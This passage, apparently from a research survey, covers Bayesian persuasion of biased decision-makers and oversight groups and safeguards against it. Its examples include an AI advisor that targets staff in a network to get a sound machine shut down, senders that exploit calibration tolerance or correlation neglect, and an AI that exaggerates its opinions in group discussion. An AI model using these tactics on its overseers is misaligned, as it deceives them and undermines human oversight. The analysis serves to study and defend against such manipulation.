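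The states must also keep occurring with the same probabilities, and her payoffs must stay the same. The advisor may change, since the theorem allows for any sequence of signals, so a new version of an AI model doesn't break the guarantee. The guarantee can fail if she has private information, as a doctor who has examined the patient does. Lin and Chen point to *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) for games in which an opponent does much better than the benchmark against a learner who has no swap regret but knows something the opponent doesn't.

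Finally, the receiver has to find out how her decisions turned out. It is enough for her to see the payoff of the action she took, or an unbiased estimate of it, but then she must sometimes take an action that looks worse to learn its payoff. A doctor may refuse to do that with patients. A judge seldom learns for certain whether the person she convicted was guilty, and an overseer who approves a long-term plan may not know for years whether it was sound. If the receiver relies on the advisor to report outcomes, the advisor can raise the tally for following its advice without giving better advice.

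## Models of overseers who learn from one another

An overseer who rarely learns how her decisions turned out can still ask her colleagues what they think. Several overseers should be harder to steer than one because their separate mistakes should partly cancel, though this depends on how they combine their opinions and who supplied the evidence behind those opinions.

### Averaging opinions

In Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, the members of a group state their beliefs in rounds. After each round, every member replaces her belief with a weighted average of her own and her colleagues' latest beliefs, using the same weights each time.

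Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain why the first round can be rational. If each member starts with an independent estimate whose errors follow a normal distribution, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average of the estimates, with more weight on the more precise ones. The mistake comes in later rounds, when members treat a colleague's second opinion as new information even though it already contains the first opinions of the people she listened to. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias", which is correlation neglect applied to colleagues' opinions.

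Suppose that A gives weight 1/2 to her own belief and 1/4 each to the beliefs of B and C, while B and C each give 1/2 to their own and 1/2 to A's. A member's influence is the weight that her initial belief carries in the final consensus. It equals the sum of the other members' influences and her own, each multiplied by the weight that person gives her:

A = A/2 + B/2 + C/2, B = A/4 + B/2, C = A/4 + C/2.

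The influences add up to 1, so they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Raising A's initial belief by 0.4 raises the consensus by 0.2, and raising B's by the same amount raises it by 0.1. If all three are equally well informed, each should count for a third. DeMarzo and colleagues found that a person's influence depends on her connections as well as her accuracy. *Influential listeners*, an experiment by Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012), found that it also depends on how many others she listens to.

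If the three are judges who start with a 0.25 belief in guilt and convict when their consensus reaches 0.5, a prosecutor who can reach only A has to raise her belief to 0.75, which he can do in a third of cases. One who can reach only B never wins, because the consensus would be 0.44 even if B were certain of guilt. If he can reach all three, he does best to show them the same report, and they convict in half of all cases. He can't do better with any combination of private reports, because the consensus still averages 0.25 across cases. A Bayesian judge with the same initial belief would also convict in at most half of cases, so the prosecutor gains nothing beyond that limit from the judges' poor weighting of one another.

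### When a naive crowd finds the truth

Golub and Jackson ask when a large group that averages in this way reaches the truth. Each member starts with the true value plus an independent error that is zero on average. They show that the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks to zero. When attention is mutual and everyone weights her contacts equally, a member's influence is her number of contacts divided by the sum of all members' contacts, so the consensus can fail to approach the truth only if someone has a disproportionate number of contacts.

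Enlarging the three-person group doesn't help if A stays at its centre. Suppose a thousand members each give half of their attention to themselves and half to A, while A gives half of hers to herself and spreads the rest among them. A's influence is still 1/2, so half of her error remains in the consensus.

Golub and Jackson prove that a small group also prevents learning if everyone else gives it at least some fixed share of attention, even indirectly. An AI system that a whole organisation consults could easily hold that position. If each overseer puts a tenth of her weight on the system's opinion, and that opinion never changes, the gap between it and the overseers' opinions shrinks by at least a tenth each round. After 22 rounds, more than 90 percent of the gap is gone, however many overseers there are and whatever they thought at first.

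Errors that the members share also won't cancel. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.3, as they might if everyone had consulted the same system, the average of any number of opinions is never more accurate than the average of 3.3 independent ones. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) adds that when the truth keeps changing, good learning requires the members' sources to differ in kind as well as be independent.

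A large group may also have few informed members. According to *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016), a network that would otherwise use everyone's information may then reflect only a fraction of it. An informed member has more influence when more people, and better-connected people, take their first opinion from her. A careful reviewer would have little influence if few colleagues heard from her first.

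### Naive herding

Averaging keeps the group's belief within the range of its members' first opinions. A judge who instead adds up her colleagues' opinions as if each were separate evidence can become far surer than anyone was at the start. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, study people who act one after another. Each person has private evidence, sees what everyone before her did, and assumes that each of them relied on private evidence alone.

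The second person is right to make this assumption about the first. The third counts the first person's evidence twice, once in the first person's action and once in the second's. The fourth counts it four times, and the count doubles with each later person, so the tenth counts it 256 times.

Suppose six judges state their beliefs in turn, starting from a prior of 0.25. The first has a report that favours guilt by 3 to 1, and each of the others has independent evidence that favours innocence by 2 to 1.

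| Judge | Correct belief in guilt, given all evidence so far | Naive judge's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.995 |

Five of the six judges have evidence of innocence, yet the last is almost certain of guilt. A prosecutor could exploit this with a single report to the first judge. If the other five have no evidence of their own and the sixth gives the verdict, she counts the report 16 times. The prosecutor can then incriminate 93 percent of innocent defendants and win convictions in 95 percent of all cases. He had to produce the copies himself in the earlier models of correlation neglect, but here the judges produce them by learning from one another.

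Fully rational people also herd, but less dangerously. Eyster and Rabin note that if rational people settle on the worse of two restaurants 40 percent of the time, they can't be more than 60 percent confident on average, and that seeing others' choices never harms them on average. Naive herders can be both wrong and certain. In simulations of a setting where rational people always learn the truth, naive herders became fully confident of the wrong answer 11 percent of the time. In another setting, three naive herders take turns forever and get new private evidence each time. Together they may never learn the truth, even though each would eventually learn it alone.

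Eyster and Rabin say they deliberately simplified their model by leaving out other common errors. One error that works against it is people's tendency to underweight what others know. Conlon et al. (2026) found in *Not Learning from Others* that people's guesses respond much less to other people's information than to their own. Eyster and Rabin had argued that this underweighting matters less in the long run than the relative weight people give early and late evidence. For example, a judge who discounts all her colleagues equally may still count the first one's report far more times than the last one's.

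### A sender who chooses whom to mislead

*When is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?* (Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2021) adds a sender to a network of people who average their beliefs with those of others. Ordinary news reaches everyone and, for at least some of them, is right more often than not. The sender pays a fixed cost for each person he targets, then sends her false messages that she can't distinguish from the news. He sends enough of them that she would become certain of the falsehood if she didn't listen to anyone else in the network. A few informed members know the truth and never change their minds. Everyone else's belief is a weighted average of the conclusion she draws from her own news and the beliefs of the people she listens to.

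To see how targeting works, suppose that an AI advisor wants staff to shut down a sound machine because its owner sells repairs. C has inspected the machine and knows that it is sound. A gives weight 1/2 to her own news and 1/4 each to B and C. B gives 1/2 to her own news and 1/2 to A. Each shuts the machine down if she thinks it more than 25 percent likely to be faulty. If the advisor targets only A, the long-run beliefs in a fault satisfy

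A = 1/2 + B/4, B = A/2,

so A's is 4/7, or 0.57, and B's is 2/7, or 0.29. Both shut the machine down, although B's own news was honest. If the advisor targets only B, her belief is 0.57 but A's is 0.14, and A keeps the machine running.

The next table varies the weight that A and B give to their own news and keeps the proportions among their other weights.

| Weight on own news | Beliefs of A and B if the advisor targets A | Beliefs of A and B if it targets both |
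|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0.13 and 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 and 0.29 | 0.71 and 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 and 0.09 | 0.95 and 0.99 |

Suppose that each shutdown is worth 1 to the advisor and that targeting a person reduces its payoff by 1.5. At a weight of 0.5, the advisor gains by targeting A, because that one target produces two shutdowns. At 0.9, it would have to target each person separately, and would lose 1.5 for each shutdown worth 1. At 0.05, it fails even if it targets both, because C's knowledge spreads. Mostagir and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, groups that rely almost entirely on one another or almost entirely on their own news are the hardest to manipulate, and those in between are the easiest.

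An AI advisor can target one more person at almost no cost, so relying on one's own news no longer protects people. Mostagir and colleagues find that when targeting is nearly free, giving less weight to one's own news always improves beliefs, provided the group contains someone who knows the truth.

The number of informed members a group needs depends on how closely connected it is. If everyone listens equally to her own news and to every colleague, and the sender targets everyone, each uninformed member's belief in the falsehood settles at

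1 / (1 + number of informed members).

Three informed members keep it down to 0.25, enough to protect the staff in the example, whether the group has ten members or ten thousand. In a ring where each person listens equally to her own news and to one neighbour, the number of informed members has to grow in proportion to the group. If people act on whatever they think is more likely than not, and targeting is cheap, every second member must be informed. Having many informed members doesn't help if they talk mostly to one another. In an example from Mostagir and colleagues, half the members know the truth, but the sender still succeeds because only one link connects them to the other half.

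In an extension of the model, people who distrust their news rely more on their colleagues, which can move a group from the safe high end of the table to the vulnerable middle. A very suspicious member can also pick up the falsehood from trusting colleagues.

Later work varies the sender's tools and aims. Jalan and Papachristou (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries*, model several manipulators in one network. Hoefer, Koglin and Tel (2025), in *Persuading Agents in Opinion Formation Games*, return to a sender who commits to a signal and shows everyone the same message. Audience members never fully give up their preconceptions, but they adjust their public opinions towards those of their neighbours. The sender has a simple best strategy for many natural aims. Hoefer and colleagues also show how to compute the best signal efficiently in several cases where the sender wants each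 person's opinion to fall within a particular range.

In *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), the members are the senders, and each has an incentive to state a more extreme opinion than she holds. If listeners take her statement literally, she multiplies her opinion by some factor, up to the end of the scale. With a factor of 1.5 and a scale that ends at 1, a member whose opinion is 0.4 reports 0.6, and one whose opinion is 0.8 reports 1. If her listeners are Bayesian, she can convey only a range in which her opinion lies. An AI system in a group discussion would have the same incentive if its goal were to move the group towards its own view.

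### Private messages to a committee

When a committee votes, a sender can do better with private messages even if every member is a perfect Bayesian. Suppose nine judges decide by majority. With one public report the judges all vote alike, and the prosecutor wins half of all cases. Instead, he sends each judge her own report. If the defendant is guilty, all nine reports are incriminating. If the defendant is innocent, then 60 percent of the time exactly five judges, chosen at random, get an incriminating report. Each judge receives one in 5/9 × 0.6 = 1/3 of innocent cases, just as in the best single investigation, so she believes guilt is 50 percent likely and votes to convict. The panel convicts in

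0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70

of all cases. Each judge votes correctly 75 percent of the time, but the panel is right only 55 percent of the time. The prosecutor never wastes a mistaken vote, because he produces either five of them or none. Nine judges who were each right 75 percent of the time independently would reach the correct majority verdict 95 percent of the time.

Listening never makes a Bayesian judge's own vote worse on average, but it can make the panel's verdict worse. The result also assumes that each judge votes for whatever she thinks more likely. A judge who considered when her vote would change the verdict would acquit, because it would do so only when exactly five judges have incriminating reports, which happens only when the defendant is innocent.

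Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, study a sender who wants people to adopt a product. Each person cares only about her own choice, while the sender's payoff depends on who adopts. They find the best private signals when each additional adopter is worth more to the sender the more people have already adopted, and when only the number of adopters matters and each is worth less than the last. In a 2017 talk, Arieli also covered a sender who needs a supermajority, and a condition that determines when a public message works as well as private ones. In the courtroom example, a prosecutor who cared about the number of votes to convict instead of the verdict would gain nothing from private reports, because each judge would still vote to convict at most half of the time.

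*Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025) shows that judges who share only some of their reports may fail to undo the prosecutor's scheme. In its example, a company needs five of nine clients to adopt its software. The clients initially think the software is good with probability 1/3, and adopt it if they come to believe it is at least as likely to be good as bad. They are Bayesian and can see the messages sent to the clients they are linked to.

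| Who sees whose messages | Links | Company's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees anyone else's | 0 | 14/15 (93%) |
| Four pairs share, one client is alone | 4 | 8/9 (89%) |
| Each sees both neighbours' in a circle | 9 | 14/15 (93%) |
| Everyone sees everyone's | 36 | 2/3 (67%) |

Pairs hinder the company because two clients with the same information act alike, so it can't always persuade exactly five. In the circle, no client sees everything her neighbour sees. The company could split each client's message into two coded halves and send one half to each of her neighbours, so that only she can see both. The example assumes a very resourceful sender, but it shows that overseers have to share everything to be sure of returning to the single Bayesian's cap. Kerman and colleagues find similar effects in networks with hierarchies or opinion leaders.

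Public messages can be more dangerous than private ones when members are naive. If the nine judges all read one public report, tell one another their opinions, and treat those opinions as independent, they count the report nine times. The prosecutor can then incriminate 88.5 percent of innocent defendants.

| How the nine judges reach a verdict | Prosecutor's best reports | Share convicted |
|---|---|---|
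| Bayesians who vote without talking | Private | 70% |
| Bayesians who share every report | Public | 50% |
| Judges who average their opinions until they agree | Public | 50% |
| Judges who treat each opinion as independent evidence | Public | 91% |

The planned disagreement that Levy and colleagues describe works better with more reports, so a larger committee of judges like those in the last row would help a sender who wants the group to believe the opposite of the truth.

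### Restoring the benefit of numbers

Separate review stops colleagues from repeating one another. If the six judges in the herding example had written down their beliefs before hearing anyone else's, and then counted each belief once, they would have reached the correct 0.03. But separate review doesn't remove repetition that comes from the sender. If nine overseers each question the same AI system privately, their evidence is still not independent, and adding up their answers would still lead them to the 91 percent result.

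A stricter voting rule helps against private messages. If the panel needs k of its n votes to convict, the prosecutor's best private reports convict

0.25 × (1 + n/k)

of defendants, as long as n/k is at most 3. With nine judges that is 70 percent for a quota of five, 57 percent for seven and 50 percent for nine, so unanimity brings back the cap. But the rule has to be strict in the direction the sender wants, and it is costly when he is honest. If the nine judges had independent evidence and each recognised a guilty defendant 75 percent of the time, a unanimous panel would convict only 7.5 percent of the guilty. Unanimity also can't help the judges who treat one another's opinions as independent, since all nine end up with the same mistaken belief.

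Independent evidence helps judges most, but only if they combine it rather than average their opinions. Suppose each of nine judges starts with a 0.25 probability of guilt and finds independent evidence that favours guilt by 2 to 1. Each moves to 0.4. If they average their opinions, they stay at 0.4 and acquit, although the correct probability is 0.994. If all nine had read the same report, 0.4 would be correct. The judges can't tell from the opinions alone which case they are in, so they need to tell one another which documents, tests and advisors their opinions came from.

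## Models of rules that limit the sender

Judges who tell one another where their opinions came from follow a rule that limits a sender's influence over them. Economists and computer scientists have studied other rules that might protect a receiver who cannot rely on her own updating of beliefs. She can insist on forecasts whose stated probabilities match how often the events happen, consult rival advisors, fix her standard of proof in advance, or limit how many messages she reads. Each rule protects her against only some biases.

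### Forecasts that come true as often as stated

An advisor is calibrated if the events it calls 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time, and the same holds for every other probability it states. Its average calibration error is the gap between the stated probability and the true frequency, averaged over all its forecasts.

A judge who takes calibrated forecasts at face value doesn't need to know the prior, understand the investigation or apply Bayes' rule, so a bias in any of these can't hurt her. If she convicts whenever the forecast is at least 0.5, at least half of the people she convicts are guilty. The 50 percent cap on convictions therefore applies again, as it does for a judge without swap regret.

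Calibrated advice need not be useful to the receiver. The prosecutor's best investigation against a Bayesian judge is already calibrated, with forecasts of 0 and 0.5, and the judge gains nothing from it. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows that an expert can pass a calibration test with any forecasts that come from averaging honest ones over groups of cases. It also shows that the expert always does at least as well against a decision-maker who minimises regret as against one who uses the test, and sometimes strictly better.

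Nobody's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so a test has to tolerate some error. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, work out how a self-interested advisor would use that tolerance on a receiver who takes its forecasts at face value. Suppose the prosecutor calls a share r of defendants 50 percent likely to be guilty and correctly clears the rest. The true frequency of guilt among the accused is 0.25/r, so his average calibration error is

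r × (0.5 − 0.25/r) = 0.5r − 0.25.

If the test tolerates an average error of ε, the prosecutor can convict a share 0.5 + 2ε of defendants. With an error of 0.25, he can convict everyone. With an error of 0.05, he can convict 60 percent, which lowers the judge's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.65. In that case, 42 percent of the defendants he forecasts as 50 percent likely to be guilty are guilty, and an auditor who knew whether each defendant was guilty would need about 140 of these forecasts before the gap reached two standard errors.

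The prosecutor puts all of his error into the forecasts that lead to convictions. Feng and Tang prove a more general result for advisors whose payoff depends only on what the receiver does. The advisor's best forecasts are too high at the top of the scale, too low at the bottom and exact in between, though in some cases there may be no forecasts that are too high, or none that are too low. They suggest this could explain why neural networks are often overconfident at the extremes, but a network's training objective may not fit their assumption about payoffs.

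A tolerance for error can even help the receiver. In one of Feng and Tang's examples, a perfectly calibrated advisor gives the same 90 percent forecast for an event that is certain and one that is only likely. If some error is allowed, the advisor forecasts 90 percent only for the likely event and reports the certain one separately, and the receiver gains from being able to tell them apart. Her payoff rises from 0 with perfect calibration to 2.2 with an average error of 0.05, but drops sharply if the tolerance is any larger.

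A small average error, like a high overall accuracy score, can hide failures in critical cases. Even the advisor that was right in 95 percent of routine cases and half of critical ones would be perfectly calibrated if it called every recommendation 90.5 percent likely to be right. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires forecasts to come true at the stated rate within each of several groups of cases. The advisor would fail this test if critical cases were one of the groups.

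### A price on miscalibration

Often nobody enforces a calibration standard, but an advisor whose forecasts fail loses its reputation. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, study a sender who faces a penalty proportional to his average calibration error. The receiver sees the forecast but not how the sender produced it.

One of their examples has the same prior and threshold as the courtroom. If the penalty for error is zero, the prosecutor cannot commit and the judge ignores him. Now suppose each unit of error is as bad for him as losing c convictions per defendant. By the formula above, incriminating another 1 percent of defendants adds half a percentage point of error, so he is tempted to do it if the judge convicts on more than a share c/2 of his incriminating reports. She is indifferent at a 50 percent chance of guilt, so she can convict on exactly that share. He wins convictions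 in 25 percent of cases when c is 1, and in 50 percent when c is 2 or more.

A higher price makes the prosecutor more credible, and he keeps the whole benefit because the judge's accuracy is 0.75 at every price. Guo and Shmaya therefore treat the price as a measure of the sender's commitment power and prove that a high enough price gives him almost his full commitment payoff in nearly every game of this kind.

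Inflated forecasts can also persist. When c is 1, in another equilibrium the prosecutor claims certainty about people who are only 50 percent likely to be guilty. The judge knows that the claim means 50 percent and convicts every time. An overseer who needed 90 percent confidence and took the claim literally would be badly misled. Guo and Shmaya found a milder case at Redfin, an American property website that labeled listings "hot homes" to indicate at least a 70 percent chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. They followed 2,150 such listings around Chicago in March 2018, and 53.1 percent received an accepted offer in that time.

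### Misreading a calibrated forecast

A receiver can distort an advisor's number even when it is calibrated. Suppose the judge with β = 2 hears that a defendant is 37 percent likely to be guilty. If she takes this at face value, she acquits. If she treats it as a clue, she reacts twice as strongly as she should to the rise from the usual 25 percent, reaches 50 percent, and convicts. The prosecutor then wins convictions against 68 percent of defendants with perfectly calibrated forecasts.

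Several calibrated forecasts can similarly mislead a judge who neglects correlation. Two forecasts of 37 percent from one investigation also raise her belief to 50 percent. Testing each forecast separately would not reveal the problem. An advisor could also report either accurate cure rates or accurate failure rates, depending on which it wanted to emphasize, and remain calibrated.

### What a rival adds

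A single sender may leave even a Bayesian receiver no better off. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study the most that such a receiver could gain. In their model, a person answers n yes-or-no questions and wants to get as many right as possible, while an AI that knows the answers wants her to say yes as often as possible. If the questions are independent, she gains nothing from the AI's best strategy. If they are related, a message that shifts her view of one question also shifts her view of others, so the AI can't always keep her at exactly even odds on each answer, and she may gain. Even then, she closes at most half of the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. Someone who is right 75 percent of the time alone could reach at most 87.5 percent.

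Adding a rival sender can help the receiver much more. As Yachbes and Tardos summarise it, Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica (2017) identified conditions under which competing senders reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. Suppose the courtroom also has a defence lawyer who gets 1 for every acquittal and can investigate the same facts as the prosecutor. If the judge convicts a group of defendants without being certain of their guilt, the defence lawyer gains by proving which of them are innocent. If she acquits a group that includes guilty people, the prosecutor gains by proving who they are. One of the lawyers can therefore gain by revealing more unless the judge knows the truth about every defendant, so in equilibrium she convicts exactly the guilty quarter. The argument fails if only one lawyer can get the decisive evidence.

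Collina and colleagues extend competition to AI advisors that hold conversations with a user. They require some weighted average of the advisors' payoffs, plus a constant, to lie within ε of the user's payoff in every situation, but no single advisor has to share the user's aims. Suppose a doctor who cares only about the patient's benefit consults two medical models. Each model's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 0.2 if she prescribes its sponsor's drug. If she has to prescribe one of the two drugs, the models' average payoff is the patient's benefit plus 0.1, and a constant of −0.1 makes it match hers exactly.

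They prove that in any equilibrium the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned advisor would give her, less 2ε, provided such an advisor could lead her to her best action. The proof has three steps:

1. If any one advisor switched to the aligned advisor's way of talking, the user would learn her best action, and the outcome would be the same whichever advisor had switched.
2. In equilibrium no advisor wants to switch, so each does at least as well as it would under that outcome.
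3. The same is therefore true of the weighted average of their payoffs, which is within ε of the user's payoff in both situations.

The condition can fail when rivals share an interest. If the doctor may also prescribe nothing, both models are biased towards prescribing something. The best constant leaves an error of 0.05, and the guarantee then allows her to lose up to 0.1. The condition is also stricter than it needs to be. If one lawyer always wants convictions and the other always wants acquittals, no mixture of their preferences depends on whether the defendant is guilty. The courtroom therefore fails the condition badly, but the truth still comes out.

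To see whether the condition might hold in practice, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, representing a person, and under 100 rephrasings of it, representing imperfectly aligned advisors. The best weighted mixture of the 100 matched the original much more closely than any single rephrasing did. They found the same with film ratings and survey answers from real people. The rephrasings probably erred in many directions, which helps a mixture, but commercial advisors may all err in the same direction. Yachbes and Tardos also cite a proof by Hossain and colleagues (2024) that equilibria between competing senders are in general very hard to compute, so real developers may not reach one.

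### Competition for a biased receiver

Competition between the two lawyers also protects many biased judges. Proof of guilt raises the overinferring judge's belief in guilt to 1, and proof of innocence lowers it to 0. Each lawyer still has a reason to reveal the truth in cases that would otherwise go against him, so she rules correctly every time instead of 57 percent of the time. The same holds for the conservative judge with χ = 0.5. If χ is above two thirds, she acquits everyone even when guilt is proven, so competition can't help her.

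It helps much less when the facts allow no proof. Suppose the only evidence against a defendant favours guilt by 1.5 to 1, and the only evidence for him favours innocence by 2 to 1. The correct belief in guilt is 0.2. The prosecutor repeats his finding in seven documents and the defence repeats its finding in two. A judge who counts every document as independent reaches odds of

(1/3) × 1.5⁷ / 2² = 1.42,

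or a belief of 0.59, and convicts. If the defence also sends seven, her belief falls to 0.04, which is far more certainty of innocence than the evidence supports. The verdict depends on who sends more paper.

Levy and colleagues model competing election campaigns aimed at voters who neglect correlation. The campaigns can manipulate these voters even when they correctly understand how informative each campaign is by itself. A well-coordinated campaign makes its pieces of good news negatively correlated, so that they tend to arrive separately, and sometimes makes all its bad news arrive together. Competition makes voters at the extremes more polarised. Moderate voters make better decisions on average, but the quality of those decisions varies more.

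Rivals who argue about public evidence protect a receiver even less, because their competing stories can leave her at her prior belief and the last framing she hears may replace the others. Proposals to have two AI systems debate in front of a person rest on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Experimenters have since tried such debates with human judges.

### Fixing the standard of proof in advance

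A receiver can also commit in advance to a stricter standard. Suppose the Bayesian judge announces that she will convict only if her belief in guilt is at least 0.75, though she would prefer to convict at anything above 0.5. The prosecutor can then incriminate only one in nine innocent defendants instead of one in three. He wins convictions against 0.25/0.75, or 33 percent, of all defendants, and the judge is right 92 percent of the time instead of 75. Without the commitment, he would use evidence that makes guilt only 50 percent likely, knowing that she would accept it.

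The rule works only if the prosecutor can produce better evidence. If the best available test also incriminates one innocent defendant in six, it can raise the judge's belief in guilt only to 0.67. She then acquits everyone and is right 75 percent of the time, whereas convicting on that test would make her right 87.5 percent of the time.

A biased judge has a further problem, because she applies the rule to the belief she actually holds.

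| Judge | Share she convicts, no rule | Her accuracy | Share she convicts, rule of 0.75 | Her accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Overinference, β = 2 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Base-rate neglect, α = 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Correlation neglect, ten copies | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Conservative, χ = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.75 |

The rule brings the overinferring judge back to the Bayesian cap, but only because her bias happens to be the size the rule corrects. It hurts the conservative judge, whose belief can never exceed 0.625. It is almost useless against correlation neglect, because the prosecutor can cancel its effect exactly by sending twice as many copies. It also does little against a prosecutor who tells a good story about the evidence. If the evidence has a probability below one third under the judge's own account,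 the prosecutor's explanation can raise her belief above 0.75.

Suppose instead that a clerk or a program records how likely each report is for guilty and innocent defendants, applies Bayes' rule, and gives the judge the probability of guilt. If she convicts when that probability reaches 0.75, her own updating no longer matters, and every judge in the table gets the Bayesian result.

The procedure's main weakness is now its inputs. If it assumes that 40 percent of defendants are guilty when the true figure is 25 percent, the judge convicts 42 percent and her accuracy is 0.83, which is still a large improvement. If it treats ten copies as independent, it has the same bias she had, and she convicts 85 percent. If it uses the advisor's own figure for how often innocent people get incriminating reports, the advisor can have everyone convicted. The procedure also works only if the judge follows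 its result. When it reports a probability of 0.8, the conservative judge privately believes 0.525, and her bias returns if she may overrule it.

Besides adopting a stricter standard, a user might commit to choosing with some randomness, which Collina and colleagues suggest doing by following the quantal response model. Their proof needs the outcome to be nearly the same whichever advisor informs her. If she always takes the best-looking action, a tiny difference in what two advisors tell her may change her choice, whereas under quantal response it changes her choice probabilities only slightly. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and λ = 10, the randomness lowers her expected payoff by at most 0.07. If an aligned advisor could teach her the value of each action to within 0.001, the guarantee weakens by at most a further 0.04. Her beliefs are still correct in this model, so she errs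 only in choosing.

She could also evaluate every advisor over a trial period and then use only the best one. Collina and colleagues show that this gives her nearly the payoff she would get with an aligned advisor. This result does not need their assumption about what an aligned advisor could teach her, but it still needs the condition on the advisors' payoffs. The trial has to measure how well she would do with each advisor, so it needs cases whose outcomes she eventually learns.

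### Limits on messages

Accepting only one report from each sender would stop the prosecutor from submitting copies of the same report. It would also protect the conservative judge from a long series of weak findings, though these could never take her past the Bayesian cap. A judge who neglects the base rate after every message would neglect it only once. An overinferring judge would still convict 68 percent of defendants, because one report is enough to mislead her.

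A looser limit is much less effective, because even two copies mislead a judge who neglects correlation. Limiting the number of documents doesn't work well either, since a sender can put ten findings from one test into ten sections of a single report. The limit has to apply to sources, so that everything from one test counts once, and the judge needs to know which test each finding came from.

Even that isn't enough if the sender plans how his reports disagree. The ten reports with nine incriminating results and one clear one looked like ten separate tests. A judge who can't trace their common design could draw one report at random and ignore the rest. She correctly understands each report by itself, so the pattern across them no longer affects her decision. In that example, a single incriminating report raises her belief only from 0.25 to 0.30, and she acquits. To win any convictions, the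 prosecutor would have to return to reports that are each convincing alone.

These limits also restrict honest advisors. If guilt starts out 25 percent likely, two independent tests that each favour guilt by 2 to 1 raise it to 57 percent, but a judge who may use only one of them reaches 40 percent and acquits. Limits on each sender fail when several senders draw on the same source, as AI advisors trained on similar data may do.

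| Safeguard | Biases it withstands | Biases that defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecasts, taken at face value | Overinference, underinference, base-rate neglect, a wrong prior | Correlation neglect across several forecasts; judging critical cases by an overall average; salience |
| Rival advisors who can reach the same facts | Overinference, base-rate neglect, mild conservatism; correlation neglect if proof is available | Extreme conservatism; correlation neglect if no evidence is conclusive; belief in whichever story fits best |
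| Stricter standard, applied to her own belief | Base-rate neglect and mild overinference | Correlation neglect, strong overinference, conservatism, belief in whichever story fits best |
| Stricter standard, applied to a computed probability | Every error in updating on the recorded evidence | Correlation neglect or a wrong prior built into the procedure; conservatism if she can overrule it |
| One report from each sender | Correlation neglect within one sender's reports; repeated conservative updating; repeated base-rate neglect | Overinference, a wrong prior, coarse thinking; correlation neglect across senders who share a source |
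| One report drawn at random from a set | Correlation neglect, including planned disagreement | Overinference, a wrong prior, coarse thinking |

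## Laboratory measurements of how people revise beliefs

The models assume a judge who reacts twice as strongly to evidence as she should, or one who counts ten copies of a report as ten separate reports. Experiments can measure how closely real people resemble these judges. In the experiments below, nobody is trying to persuade anyone. The experimenter supplies the evidence, chance determines its content, and participants earn more if their beliefs are accurate.

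### Bags, balls and decks of cards

In the standard design, a participant learns that one bag holds 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, and that another holds the reverse. A computer picks a bag with known probabilities, draws a ball and shows it to her. She then states how likely it is that the ball came from each bag. The bonus rule gives her the best chance of winning if she reports her true belief.

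Taking logarithms of Grether's rule turns it into a straight line:

ln(reported odds) = α × ln(prior odds) + β × ln(likelihood ratio).

Researchers fit this line to many answers. When the two bags are equally likely, the logarithm of the prior odds is zero, so the answers depend only on β. Suppose a participant sees a red ball and says that the mostly red bag is 65 percent likely, when the correct figure is 70 percent. Her β is ln(0.65/0.35) / ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.73. To estimate α, the experimenter has to use unequal priors. If the mostly red bag has a prior of 25 percent and she answers 45 percent after a red ball, then with the same β her α is 0.75. Her answer is close to the correct 43.75 percent because her two mistakes nearly cancel.

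Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review concluded that underinference was "by far the dominant direction of bias", and that it was worse when the evidence was stronger. Its appendix lists more than 500 experimental treatments from 21 papers in which participants used signals like these to judge between two possibilities. On that evidence, a single β below 1 would describe most people, and the prosecutor would find most judges harder to persuade than a Bayesian.

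### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that none of those treatments used a signal that was right less than 60 percent of the time. They ran an experiment with 500 people recruited online, using two decks of cards and 16 strengths of evidence, from a card that pointed to the right deck 50.5 percent of the time to one that did so about 95 percent of the time.

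Participants underinferred from strong cards, as in earlier work, but overinferred from weak ones. They treated the very weakest as about twice as strong as they were. If S is the true strength of a signal, measured as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, the strength that participants perceived was on average close to

0.88 × S^0.76.

The table applies this formula to a person who starts with even odds.

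| Accuracy of the signal, and correct belief | Belief by the formula | Weight on the evidence (Bayesian = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% | 2.25 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.29 |
| 60% | 60.9% | 1.09 |
| 64% | 64.1% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 72.0% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 83.2% | 0.73 |
| 95% | 88.1% | 0.68 |

The bias changes direction at a signal accuracy of about 64 percent. Errors on weak signals are just one or two percentage points, so they matter only if they add up.

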